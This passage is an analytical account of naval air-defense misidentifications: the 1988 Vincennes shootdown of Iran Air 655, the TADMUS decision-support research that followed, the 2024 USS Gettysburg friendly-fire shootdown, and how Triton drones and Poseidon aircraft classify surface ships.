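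The first public account repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The crew had given the speed as 445 knots, about 512 miles an hour, but the tapes showed 383 knots, about 440 miles an hour, at impact.

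### How a civilian code became a military one

In 1988 all aircraft could use IFF Mode III, but only military aircraft used Mode II, and the crew had intelligence linking Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor read replies on a separate control unit, which picked them up from a selected area of sky. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the area covered by the control unit stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand.

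Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the Mode II reply. The cruiser would normally have been too far away to receive it, but strong ducting that day, up to about 485 ft, could have carried the signal. The supervisor then attributed the reply to the airliner. CEC's designers worried about computers making this kind of association error, but here a person made it. Aegis never held a Mode II reply for the track. When the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped to maintain the air picture, interrogated the aircraft again, he got only a Mode III reply.

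The crew kept the label "F-14" despite receiving only a momentary military transponder reply and a persistent civilian one. A commander with those two replies should probably have doubted the military one, but several people had already heard "F-14" over the ship's internal voice circuit.

### Why people reported a descent

The altitude error is harder to explain, because the tactical information coordinator had the correct altitude on a small text display at his console. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading from that display when he reported the altitude.

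Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice, and they proposed *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The coordinator believed an F-14 was ignoring warnings and closing on the ship, and would have expected an attacker to descend. Stress and fatigue would make the distortion more likely. The explanation fits the testimony, but the two advisers reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and nobody could test it on the event itself.

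Fogarty also suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The numbers fit this quite well. The coordinator remembered giving updates every mile from 11 miles inwards. If listeners heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet, they would have thought the aircraft was descending 1,000 ft per mile, the rate Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 ft when it was 10 miles away. This does not rule out scenario fulfillment, since someone who expects a dive is more likely to mistake a falling range for an altitude.

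The displays made the error easy to miss. The captain and his advisers watched four large screens that showed each track's position, course, speed and label but could not show its altitude in real time. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to look down at a console, read a number and compare it with one he remembered.

Another proposed cause is a change of track number. Flight 655 began as track 4474 on the data network and became 4131 before it was 30 miles from the ship. The old number then belonged to a different aircraft. At 0652, a console operator called up 4474 and for five seconds saw an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 ft and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots in the ship's report. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have been given the other aircraft's altitude. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, later argued that a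 track-number problem had contributed.

Fogarty ruled out a crossover on the network because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have used the old number, 4474. The timing is stronger evidence against a mix-up. The system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, so by 0653:40 at the latest, and the coordinator remembered making his reports after that. A mix-up could explain the earlier memories of a descent but is unlikely to explain the last ones. Some doubt remains because the tapes do not record what the captain and his closest advisers called up on their own consoles.

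### Who could have checked

Rogers had moved his most trusted air defense officer to the seat beside him to advise on air threats to the whole force. An officer with little experience took the ship-level post that the adviser would otherwise have filled. The adviser also had to talk by radio to the admiral's staff about both the gunboats and the aircraft. Fogarty thought these duties made the adviser less able to judge the track for himself. He also thought that the coordinator had stepped into a leading role because he considered the inexperienced officer weak.

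The coordinator broke in on the voice circuit whenever he could, and was shouting by the end. The adviser passed the coordinator's reports to Rogers without looking at the altitude on his own console, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them." Three other people supported the reports, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached their view independently. If all four were reacting to the same voice, their agreement did not make the reports more reliable.

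Rogers was commanding by negation and had his own screen on the gunboats. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. He had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited until about 10, which at 380 knots gave him roughly another minute and a half. By then the aircraft was within the 13-mile range of the Maverick missiles that Iran was known to have. Rogers showed restraint by waiting, but no one rechecked the aircraft's altitude during that time.

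### Whether the errors changed the outcome

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false F-14 label and the altitude reports influenced Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe thought the label made little difference, because Rogers would have had to treat an "unknown, assumed enemy" in the same way. He also doubted that the altitude report was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 ft and nine miles could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

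The disagreement comes down to how strongly a climb counts against an attack. In the language of probability:

odds of a fighter after the observation = odds before × P(observation if fighter) ÷ P(observation if airliner)

Suppose, for illustration, that the other evidence made a fighter four times as likely as an airliner, and that 20 percent of attacking fighters would still be climbing at that range, compared with 98 percent of airliners just after take-off. A correct report of a climb would then lower the probability of a fighter from 80 percent to about 45 percent, while a false report of a descent would raise it above 99 percent. Crowe's position implies that attackers climb almost as often as airliners do. That seems too strong, given that Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs of harmless intent. But even a 45 percent probability might not have stopped a captain who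 believed he had seconds left.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and provides a natural comparison. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular airline flight and said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember this. The ship's captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, was emitting no fighter radar, and was of a type with little ability to attack ships. The *USS Vincennes Case Study* also reports that Carlson thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison somewhat favors the Sides, since the airliner was not heading toward it and the ship was not in a gunfight.

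Neither ship could send anyone to identify Flight 655 by sight. The carrier USS Forrestal, outside the Gulf, launched an F-14 and an E-2C in the same minute the airliner took off, but no fighter was close enough to inspect it. Fogarty called visual identification the only positive means of telling an airliner from an attacker.

### Objections to the official account

Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. The ship's position complicates that argument. In radio warnings, the Vincennes's crew claimed to be in international waters. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case before the International Court of Justice, places the cruiser in Iran's territorial sea and the airliner in Iranian airspace. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies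 and Training, an American oral history organization, also places the ship in Iran's territorial sea. Crowe conceded on American television in 1992 that the ship had been there.

The ship's position matters for the human factors as well as for the law. Crowe observed that operating close to an airfield reduces the warning time that Aegis is meant to provide. Some of the time pressure therefore came from the earlier choice to pursue the boats north.

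Critics of Rogers consider that choice reckless. Gunboats had fired near his helicopter, and he closed on them at high speed. When he asked permission to shoot, the admiral's staff asked him to confirm that the boats were not leaving, and he replied that they were approaching. Fogarty accepted this, and recorded that Rogers had been ready to break off until they turned towards him. Carlson, who had watched the cruiser operate in the weeks before, publicly criticised the ship in 1989 as too aggressive.

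Iran rejected the claim of mistaken identity. It pointed out that the cruiser carried the airline timetable and that Flight 655 was the only flight due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning. But officers on the Sides heard the Vincennes report an F-14 before it fired, which is hard to reconcile with the crew knowing that the target was an airliner. The timetable is better evidence that the crew checked it poorly than that they meant to shoot down an airliner.

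The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, also investigated. ICAO (1989) found the flight crew properly qualified, and its investigators found a flight profile consistent with a commercial aircraft, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported. Iran objected that ICAO had taken much of its account from the Pentagon's report, which had hundreds of deletions. The objection is reasonable with regard to what the crew said and believed. Fogarty had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorders.

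According to UPI's (1988) report of ICAO's findings, American ships sent four warnings on the civil distress frequency, three from the Vincennes and one from the Sides. The pilots may not have been listening, or may not have realised that the "unidentified aircraft" was theirs. Only one warning specified the airliner's transponder code. Fogarty's timeline lists a warning of this kind from the Sides at 0653, about a minute before impact. The Vincennes crew could not hear the pilots talking normally to air traffic control on another channel, so they treated the lack of reply to the warnings as evidence against the aircraft.

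Obeying a vague challenge could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways crew turned as the frigate USS Halyburton directed and nearly collided with another airliner.

Iran and the United States ended their case at the International Court of Justice by agreement, before the court decided who was right. The court removed the case from its list on 22 February 1996, according to its *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*.

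### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy disciplined nobody. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air defense adviser, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had also asked for research on stress among crews of ships with complex command systems.

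After the shootdown, the Office of Naval Research sponsored a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to both the Vincennes and the Stark, which had made the opposite error by not defending itself against a real attack. A display that only made officers slower to shoot would have helped the Vincennes but endangered the Stark.

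Researchers built a simulated combat information center and ran teams through air defense scenarios. They varied the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts, and could degrade individual sensors. They recorded what each team member did and classified the errors with a method from industrial accident investigation. The baseline scenarios simulated peacekeeping near a coast, with many events happening at once. From these scenarios, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) concluded in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the Navy's existing systems did not serve even experienced officers well.

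The team then designed a prototype with six display modules for a ship's senior decision makers. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) reports that the team based the design on strategies people already use for short, ambiguous decisions and involved experienced practitioners extensively. Morrison and colleagues built the displays around two of these strategies. In *recognition-primed* reasoning, an officer matches a situation to a familiar pattern and acts on it. In *explanation-based* reasoning, the officer builds a story that accounts for the evidence and looks for what does not fit.

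For the first, the prototype plotted a track's height and distance over time, which made a climb visible. For the second, it listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, and the assumptions each explanation needed. A label such as "F-14" shows none of this information. The following table applies the idea to Flight 655, using evidence from Fogarty's inquiry.

| Evidence | If it is an attacking F-14 | If it is an airliner |
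|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | Counts against, though an attack is still possible | Expected |
| Civilian code throughout | Possible; Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III | Expected |
| One military reply | Expected, if this aircraft sent it | Must have come from elsewhere |
| Course towards the ship, inside an airway | Possible | Possible |
| No answer to warnings | Expected | The pilots were not listening or did not recognise themselves |
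| No radar emissions | The pilot has the radar off | The ship missed the airliner's weather radar |

The table shows that the case that the aircraft was a fighter depends heavily on one reply that nobody could reproduce. It also shows the limits of the method. If a supervisor attaches a reply to the wrong aircraft, the display will include false evidence that looks as solid as the rest. An officer also has to find time to read the display while fighting gunboats, with under four minutes available.

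### What the experiments established

The baseline finding shows that good officers struggled with the old equipment in difficult scenarios. It does not give an error rate for the new displays or show how many misidentifications they would prevent. Testing continued late into the programme. After seven years, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, was still setting out plans to study the displays together with team training. *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined usability rather than whether officers identified aircraft correctly.

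Laboratory experiments could not reproduce the fear of death or weeks of warnings about a particular enemy. Participants in a simulation also know that something will happen, whereas a crew at sea watches thousands of harmless aircraft. In an experiment with tactical teams from the same period, training improved performance, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. The stress applied may have been too mild, so the result does not show that stress matters little in combat.

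The programme's influence is best documented in training. McCarthy and colleagues described an interactive, self-paced trainer that drew its content from TADMUS findings. There is little public evidence that the Navy installed the for-and-against displays aboard its ships. The track histories that CEC operators can call up are part of the same idea, but the similarity alone does not show that they came from TADMUS.

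## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from its own strike group as the jet returned to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet 92 seconds after firing at the first but missed, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). Its crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking shipping for about a year. USS Vincennes, another American Aegis cruiser, had shot down an airliner 36 years earlier.

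Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, the commander of another strike group, oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released his 152-page report on 4 December 2025 but blacked out many of its conclusions, as Air Force Times reported. Outsiders therefore know much more about what went wrong than about how the investigators weighed the causes.

### The night of 21–22 December

The Truman entered the Red Sea about a week before the shootdown. The Gettysburg had been operating elsewhere and rejoined the carrier on 18 December. The cruiser was the group's air defense command ship, although it had been back for only three days.

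On 21 December the Truman's jets struck Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time. The Houthis responded with missiles and drones sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and the strike group spent several hours defending itself, as Fabey reported in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air.

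Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to help defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. The defending jets were later ordered back to the carrier.

Press accounts give different times for the shots. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) puts them at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. local time. Air Force Times gives the same minutes but places the events before midnight Zulu (UTC). Zulu must be right, because US Central Command's first statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, put the shootdown in the early morning of 22 December. Red Sea time is three hours ahead of Zulu, so the Gettysburg fired at about 2:25 a.m. local time. The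 table assumes that the earlier times in Air Force Times are also Zulu.

| Zulu time | Local time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | 20:00 | The strike on Yemen begins |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | 21:00 to just after midnight | Link 16 is down |
| Before 23:25 | Before 02:25 | The jets return; the cruiser's combat information center changes watch; a helicopter lands on the cruiser |
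| 23:25 | 02:25 | The first missile destroys a Super Hornet; a lawyer on the group's staff notices friendly tracks where others see a cruise missile |
| 92 seconds after the first shot | 02:26 | The cruiser fires at a second Super Hornet |
| Soon afterwards | Soon afterwards | The cruiser targets a third jet but does not fire |
| About 23:30 | 02:30 | The staff officer monitoring the battle has still not ordered a cease-fire |

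The jet the cruiser destroyed was working as a tanker and had refuelled the second jet shortly before. The tanker's crew saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone, but the missile then changed course towards them.

The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and waited, with a hand on the ejection handle, while the missile's motor burned out. The crew estimated that the missile passed "one to two plane lengths" behind them. A Super Hornet is about 60 ft long, so this is consistent with the 100 ft reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

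### How friendly jets became unknown contacts

Watchstanders on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. When the remaining jets appeared on their displays labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", the team took them for missiles.

The jets' flight path would not have ruled out their being missiles, since a missile aimed at the carrier may descend towards it just as a landing jet does. Speed is a better clue, because a jet typically begins a night approach at about 250 knots and then slows, while a subsonic anti-ship missile flies at 500 knots or more. But several systems should have identified the jets before anyone had to judge them by their movement.

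TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the IFF faults and quotes the investigation at length. Several watchstanders described frequent, intermittent faults. Sometimes the display showed stale replies, which presumably marked where an aircraft had been shortly before. At other times it failed to show encrypted Mode 5 replies. The system also failed to correlate replies with CEC, so a ship could receive a valid reply and still show a track without an identity. It also produced "spiral tracks", apparently false paths that curled away from the real aircraft.

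Defense-Aerospace also mentions a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Its only source is "one account of the report", so the figure is uncertain, but the other accounts also describe frequent faults.

The jets' broadcasts over Link 16 should have given the cruiser a second way to recognise them. According to TWZ, investigators found that the cruiser's Link 16 had performed badly for weeks and had lost connection many times in the days and hours before the shootdown.

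The three-hour outage that evening does not fully explain the shootdown, because it ended more than two hours before the first shot. It may have made it harder to keep track of which jets had taken off and returned. The investigators also listed a separate fault in the messages that carry each aircraft's position and identity. That fault could leave a friendly jet unlabelled even when the link was working.

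Business Insider reported that early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units. The problems affected identification, tracking and weapons coordination. The ship therefore went into its first night of strikes with problems the Navy had known about for weeks or months.

An E-2D Hawkeye was overhead, but its radar was malfunctioning. The cruiser had also reduced the coverage of its own SPY-1 radar while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The crew could therefore have lacked a continuous radar track of the jets' flight from Yemen, which would have helped distinguish them from missiles. A jet detected only near the end of its flight would seem to have just appeared.

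Some radio messages to and from the returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. The cruiser's crew could have identified the jets by radio without the tracking software, but they would have needed a reason to call.

These layers offer less protection than their number suggests, because IFF replies, Link 16 positions and the Hawkeye's tracks all pass through the cruiser's combat system before an operator sees a label. Suppose, for illustration, that four independent checks each miss a friendly jet one time in ten. All four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. If the combat system failed to match identities to tracks once in 100 times, that single fault would be about a hundred times as common as all four checks failing together.

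### Why silence looked like evidence

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had changed as the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know IFF was failing. Reports of the faults had also not travelled properly up the chain of command.

An operator sees an unlabelled contact when a missile or an aircraft with a broken transponder does not answer the ship. The operator sees the same thing when an aircraft answers correctly but the ship fails to receive the answer, display it or attach it to the right track.

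How much the silence should count depends on how often a friendly aircraft would appear silent. Suppose that, before checking IFF, an officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a contact is a missile. With working equipment, suppose that a friendly jet fails to answer one time in 40, while a missile never answers. Silence is then 40 times as likely from a missile as from a jet:

odds of a missile = (1 ÷ 9) × 40 ≈ 4.4, or a probability of about 82 percent

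If the ship's IFF is not working, every contact is silent, so silence is not evidence of a missile and the probability that a contact is one stays at 10 percent. An officer who wrongly believes that the equipment works will treat the silence as evidence and conclude that the contact is probably a missile.

If there is even a one-in-ten chance of a fault that blocks every reply, a friendly jet will appear silent about 12 percent of the time. The probability that a silent contact is a missile then falls from 82 percent to about 48 percent. Given how many watchstanders described frequent faults, it would have been reasonable for the officer to assume at least a one-in-ten chance of such a fault.

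A fault of this kind also makes a second mistake more likely. Two friendly jets in a row will rarely be silent if transponders fail independently, so a second silent contact looks like the next missile in a salvo. But if the fault is in the ship, the second jet will be silent for the same reason as the first. A crew could detect the fault by checking whether an aircraft it has already identified is also failing to answer. This check is less reliable when the fault is intermittent, since the equipment might work for one aircraft and fail for the next.

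Investigators said the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Air Force Times. They also found that people up and down the chain of command relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. This resembles automation bias, but advising operators to trust a machine less does little to help here, because they can only adjust their trust to a system's current condition if they have information about it. The earlier failures were a general warning about the equipment, but the new watch had no warning that it was failing that night.

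### The calls to stop

The captain decided to fire, rather than Aegis engaging automatically. This gave other people, who had more information than he did, a chance to stop him.

The lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on the supposed cruise missile at 23:25. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." News of a "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for a possible attack on friendly forces, spread through the staff. But the battle watch captain, who monitored operations for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report. An order had to reach the cruiser within 92 seconds to prevent the second shot.

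People on the cruiser either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. An airborne Navy helicopter commander saw the missile flash overhead and told investigators there had been no warning before the shot.

The investigation concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Command by negation gave the admiral the power to veto it, but a veto works only if the senior officer understands what is about to happen and the order arrives in time. A staff that learns of a mistake from the first explosion is too late to veto the first shot, and here it had a minute and a half to prevent the second.

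WVTF reported that the third jet escaped because somebody aboard the Gettysburg shouted "abort". This is the best evidence that a challenge from the crew could have worked earlier. But a challenge would not necessarily have been easy before the first shot, when fewer people had reason to suspect a mistake.

### A cruiser apart from its strike group

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea since the deployment began.

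The strike group had not practised much beforehand either. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group but cut it to two days because the East Coast was short of the supply ships that refuel warships at sea. One strike group official told investigators that the group had to tick off each item and move to the next, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

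The Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike on 21 December. The air wing circulated an air defense plan that the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved, and the plan did not reach every unit. The Aviationist reported that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the strike would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. This lack of understanding probably contributed as much to the shootdown as any missing message from the jets. A watchstander who knows that several aircraft are still out, and roughly where they will come back, has a reason to doubt that an unknown contact on that route is hostile.

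Fatigue may have contributed. Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, while others had only just taken over. A tired operator may remember that a system was failing earlier but be slow to connect this with a new contact, while someone who has just come on watch may be alert but unaware of the failure.

Investigators criticised a lack of *forceful backup*, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly, and stepping in if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. According to Task & Purpose, they found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told the outlet that the ship's watchstanders were not adequately trained or proficient.

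The investigators criticized Hodges most harshly, writing that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, The Washington Times and Breaking Defense. TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which is probably an error. The investigators also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited what he could do.

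Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Some outlets reported that the Navy had "relieved" him, the Navy's term for any handover of command. The Washington Times noted that he had completed a normal two-year tour and that the public version of the report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the group's equipment problems and lack of practice.

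### Training or software

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training together, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, although the same article describes the malfunctions in IFF and in the Hawkeye's radar.

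The officials who briefed reporters that day were more open about the software. One said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". He also described several faults in the Aegis software that posed risks to ships defending themselves in combat.

Comparison with other ships gives good reason to emphasize the role of people. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and many of them presumably had the same software fault. Yet the Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet there. If other crews coped with the software, something about this crew or its situation must explain why it did not. The finding that people had enough information and time also supports the emphasis on people.

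But the comparison with other ships has limits, because the Gettysburg's equipment may have been in worse condition than theirs and some near misses may not have been made public. Central Command's first statement mentioned the jet that the cruiser destroyed but not the second and third jets. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone and missed because of a technical fault, according to Business Insider. The German ship had a different crew and equipment, so the incident is not evidence about Aegis software, but it suggests that misidentification in the Red Sea was not limited to one badly prepared cruiser.

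The investigators judged whether Hodges's decision was right given all the information available to him, which is a narrower question than what caused the shootdown. His decision could be wrong by that standard even if he would have been very unlikely to make it with working displays. If the software had labelled the jets as friendly, even a tired crew that had not understood the strike plan would probably have let them land.

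On the evidence released, both readings are partly right, and the Navy's summary is incomplete. A better-prepared crew might well have caught the error despite the faults. But the faults turned a lack of preparation into two missile launches, and better training on the Gettysburg would not have removed them from other ships. The failure to tell the new watch about IFF supports both readings, because somebody should have told them at the handover, but a safety-critical system should not depend on a tired person remembering to do so.

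### Repairs and retraining

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. Officials said contractors had fixed software problems quickly, though the official who discussed the IFF fault said the wider repair was still in progress. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by the organisation that develops tactics for its surface ships, and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to incorporate lessons from accidents into training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of units and commands.

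The aircrew had seen little sign of such changes in the first weeks. Investigators found that the crew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing another shootdown or holding anyone accountable, and concluded that this was why the crew's private accounts of the night ended up on social media.

The money and the number of initiatives measure effort, but not how much safer a returning jet is. More useful figures would be how often an Aegis ship now fails to attach a valid IFF reply to the correct track, and how long its crew takes to notice. A senior official told reporters that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

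A repair that makes replies appear more often would help, but crews could still miss a failure. The danger could even increase slightly, because crews would have more reason to believe that a missing reply meant the aircraft had not answered on the rare occasions when the equipment broke down. The console would also need to show whether an aircraft has not answered or the system cannot receive its reply.

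### Comparison with the Vincennes

Aboard the Vincennes in 1988, Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civilian code, but the crew misread or misreported them, and a supervisor attached a real military identification reply to the wrong aircraft. In 2024, the Gettysburg's systems failed to label friendly jets as friendly because the replies that would have identified them were missing, out of date or separated from their tracks.

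The two cases are partly alike. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Both crews were also expecting an attack after fighting real enemies earlier the same day, and both interpreted an ambiguous contact to match that expectation.

The difference matters most for how an officer with doubts could have checked the identification. An officer on the Vincennes could have read the altitude twice from the right console and seen that the aircraft was climbing. On the Gettysburg, a second look at the IFF display might have repeated the error, so asking the carrier which of its jets had not yet landed would have been more useful.

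## Triton and Poseidon: sorting surface ships from outside the strike group

A ship making 15 knots takes 20 hours to cover 300 nautical miles, so a strike group often has hours to identify one in open water, whereas the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had minutes at most to identify an aircraft. To sort large numbers of ships, the Navy mainly uses two aircraft from outside the strike group, the uncrewed MQ-4C Triton and the crewed P-8A Poseidon.

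### Watching and investigating

The Triton is an unarmed drone derived from the Air Force's Global Hawk. It tracks ships over a wide area for up to a day and passes their positions to others. The Poseidon, which carries torpedoes and anti-ship missiles, takes a closer look at the ships that matter. The War Zone's *P-8 Poseidon Crews Controlling MQ-4C Triton Drones Becoming A Reality* quotes a Poseidon pilot, interviewed some years ago, who said that the Triton often gave crews updated positions on contacts of interest. Because the drone does the wide search, the Poseidon can stay farther from danger.

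Frequent updates matter because ships move while the Poseidon is on its way. Suppose the Poseidon is 440 nautical miles from a suspicious ship, about an hour's flight. If nobody watches the ship during that hour and it makes 15 knots, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. With 1,000 ships spread evenly over the 240,000 square nautical miles within a Triton's horizon, the circle would contain about three other ships. A Triton that keeps tracking the suspicious ship can lead the Poseidon to the right one.

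The drone can also send the crew video of what to look for. On 2 June 2016 a Triton and a Poseidon exchanged full-motion video in flight for the first time, according to NAVAIR's *MQ-4C Triton UAS demonstrates new capabilities during flight test*. Commander Daniel Papp, who led the Triton team, said in Shephard Media's *MQ-4C Triton in new navy testing* that a crew could become familiar with a contact and the vessels around it well before arriving.

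A Triton can cover more than 2.7 million square miles in one mission, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026). At about 300 knots it flies 7,200 nautical miles in a day, so if the coverage figure is in statute miles, it implies a strip roughly 280 nautical miles wide. The drone sees most of that strip only in passing, and a ship making 15 knots may be 90 nautical miles from its recorded position six hours later. Operators have to choose between covering a large area once and watching a smaller one continuously.

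### The crew ashore and the route to the carrier

Five people in a ground station operate each Triton, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (2025). An air vehicle operator supervises the flight, mainly by setting routes rather than handling the controls. Two mission payload operators work the sensors, another specialist coordinates the collection of radio signals, and a tactical coordinator directs the mission. The pilot quoted by The War Zone expected these crews to work from Jacksonville, Florida, while the aircraft take off from bases such as Sigonella in Sicily. A flight can outlast a shift, so crews have to hand over to their successors before they have sorted all the ships. The Gettysburg's change of watch showed that information can get lost in a handover.

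The crew sees the sensor data through Minotaur, software that combines the feeds from radar, cameras and communications systems. The Navy plans to put the same software on an upgraded Poseidon. In Defense One's *The Navy's dynamic sub-hunting duo*, Captain Josh Guerre, who manages the Triton programme, said operators of both aircraft and their support staff would then see the same feeds in real time. A second crew could check the first crew's label against the original image instead of accepting a summary. If both crews only read the label, their agreement would add little evidence that it was correct, as when two ships both take their tracks from CEC.

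From the ground station, the Triton's data go to tactical and information operations centers, which serve the fleet and the joint commands. The Navy has published little about how the data then reach a carrier. NAVAIR's *Now streaming* describes an older trial aboard USS George Washington in which commanders received several live video feeds and exchanged data with intelligence centers ashore. That trial was not specific to the Triton, but it suggests that analysts ashore generally process the data and the carrier uses the results.

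DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton* reports that, as of fiscal 2025, the Navy had not fully implemented its plan for tasking the aircraft and for processing and distributing what it collects. The Navy also had not demonstrated a reliable way to collect the drone's signals intelligence. A carrier within reach of a Triton's sensors could therefore miss some of the useful information they pick up.

A drone can also share its tracks more directly, by putting them on the network that the ships already use. Defense Advancement reported that in April 2021, during a Pacific Fleet exercise off San Diego, an MQ-9A standing in for the MQ-9B SeaGuardian passed Link 16 data to Navy surface ships. General Atomics, which makes the smaller, slower SeaGuardian, is also promoting it as a partner for the Poseidon. Because the exercise tested a data connection and used a substitute aircraft, it is weak evidence of how well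 a carrier group could rely on SeaGuardian to sort traffic. The public record offers no error rates for that task.

### How software classifies a ship

An ordinary search radar shows a ship as little more than a dot. To learn the ship's type, the radar has to form an image, and one common method (inverse synthetic aperture radar) uses the ship's own motion. As the ship rolls and pitches, its masthead moves towards and away from the radar faster than its deck does. The radar separates the parts of the ship by these small differences in speed and by their distance:

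range resolution = c ÷ 2B

cross-range resolution = λ ÷ 2Δθ

Here c is the speed of light, B the range of frequencies in the pulse, λ the wavelength and Δθ the angle, in radians, through which the ship turns relative to the radar while the image forms. A radar with a bandwidth of 150 MHz can separate points whose distances from the radar differ by one metre. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a turn of 1.7 degrees separates points half a metre apart across the line of sight. These values are illustrative, not the Triton's specifications. In a flat calm the ship hardly turns, so the image blurs.

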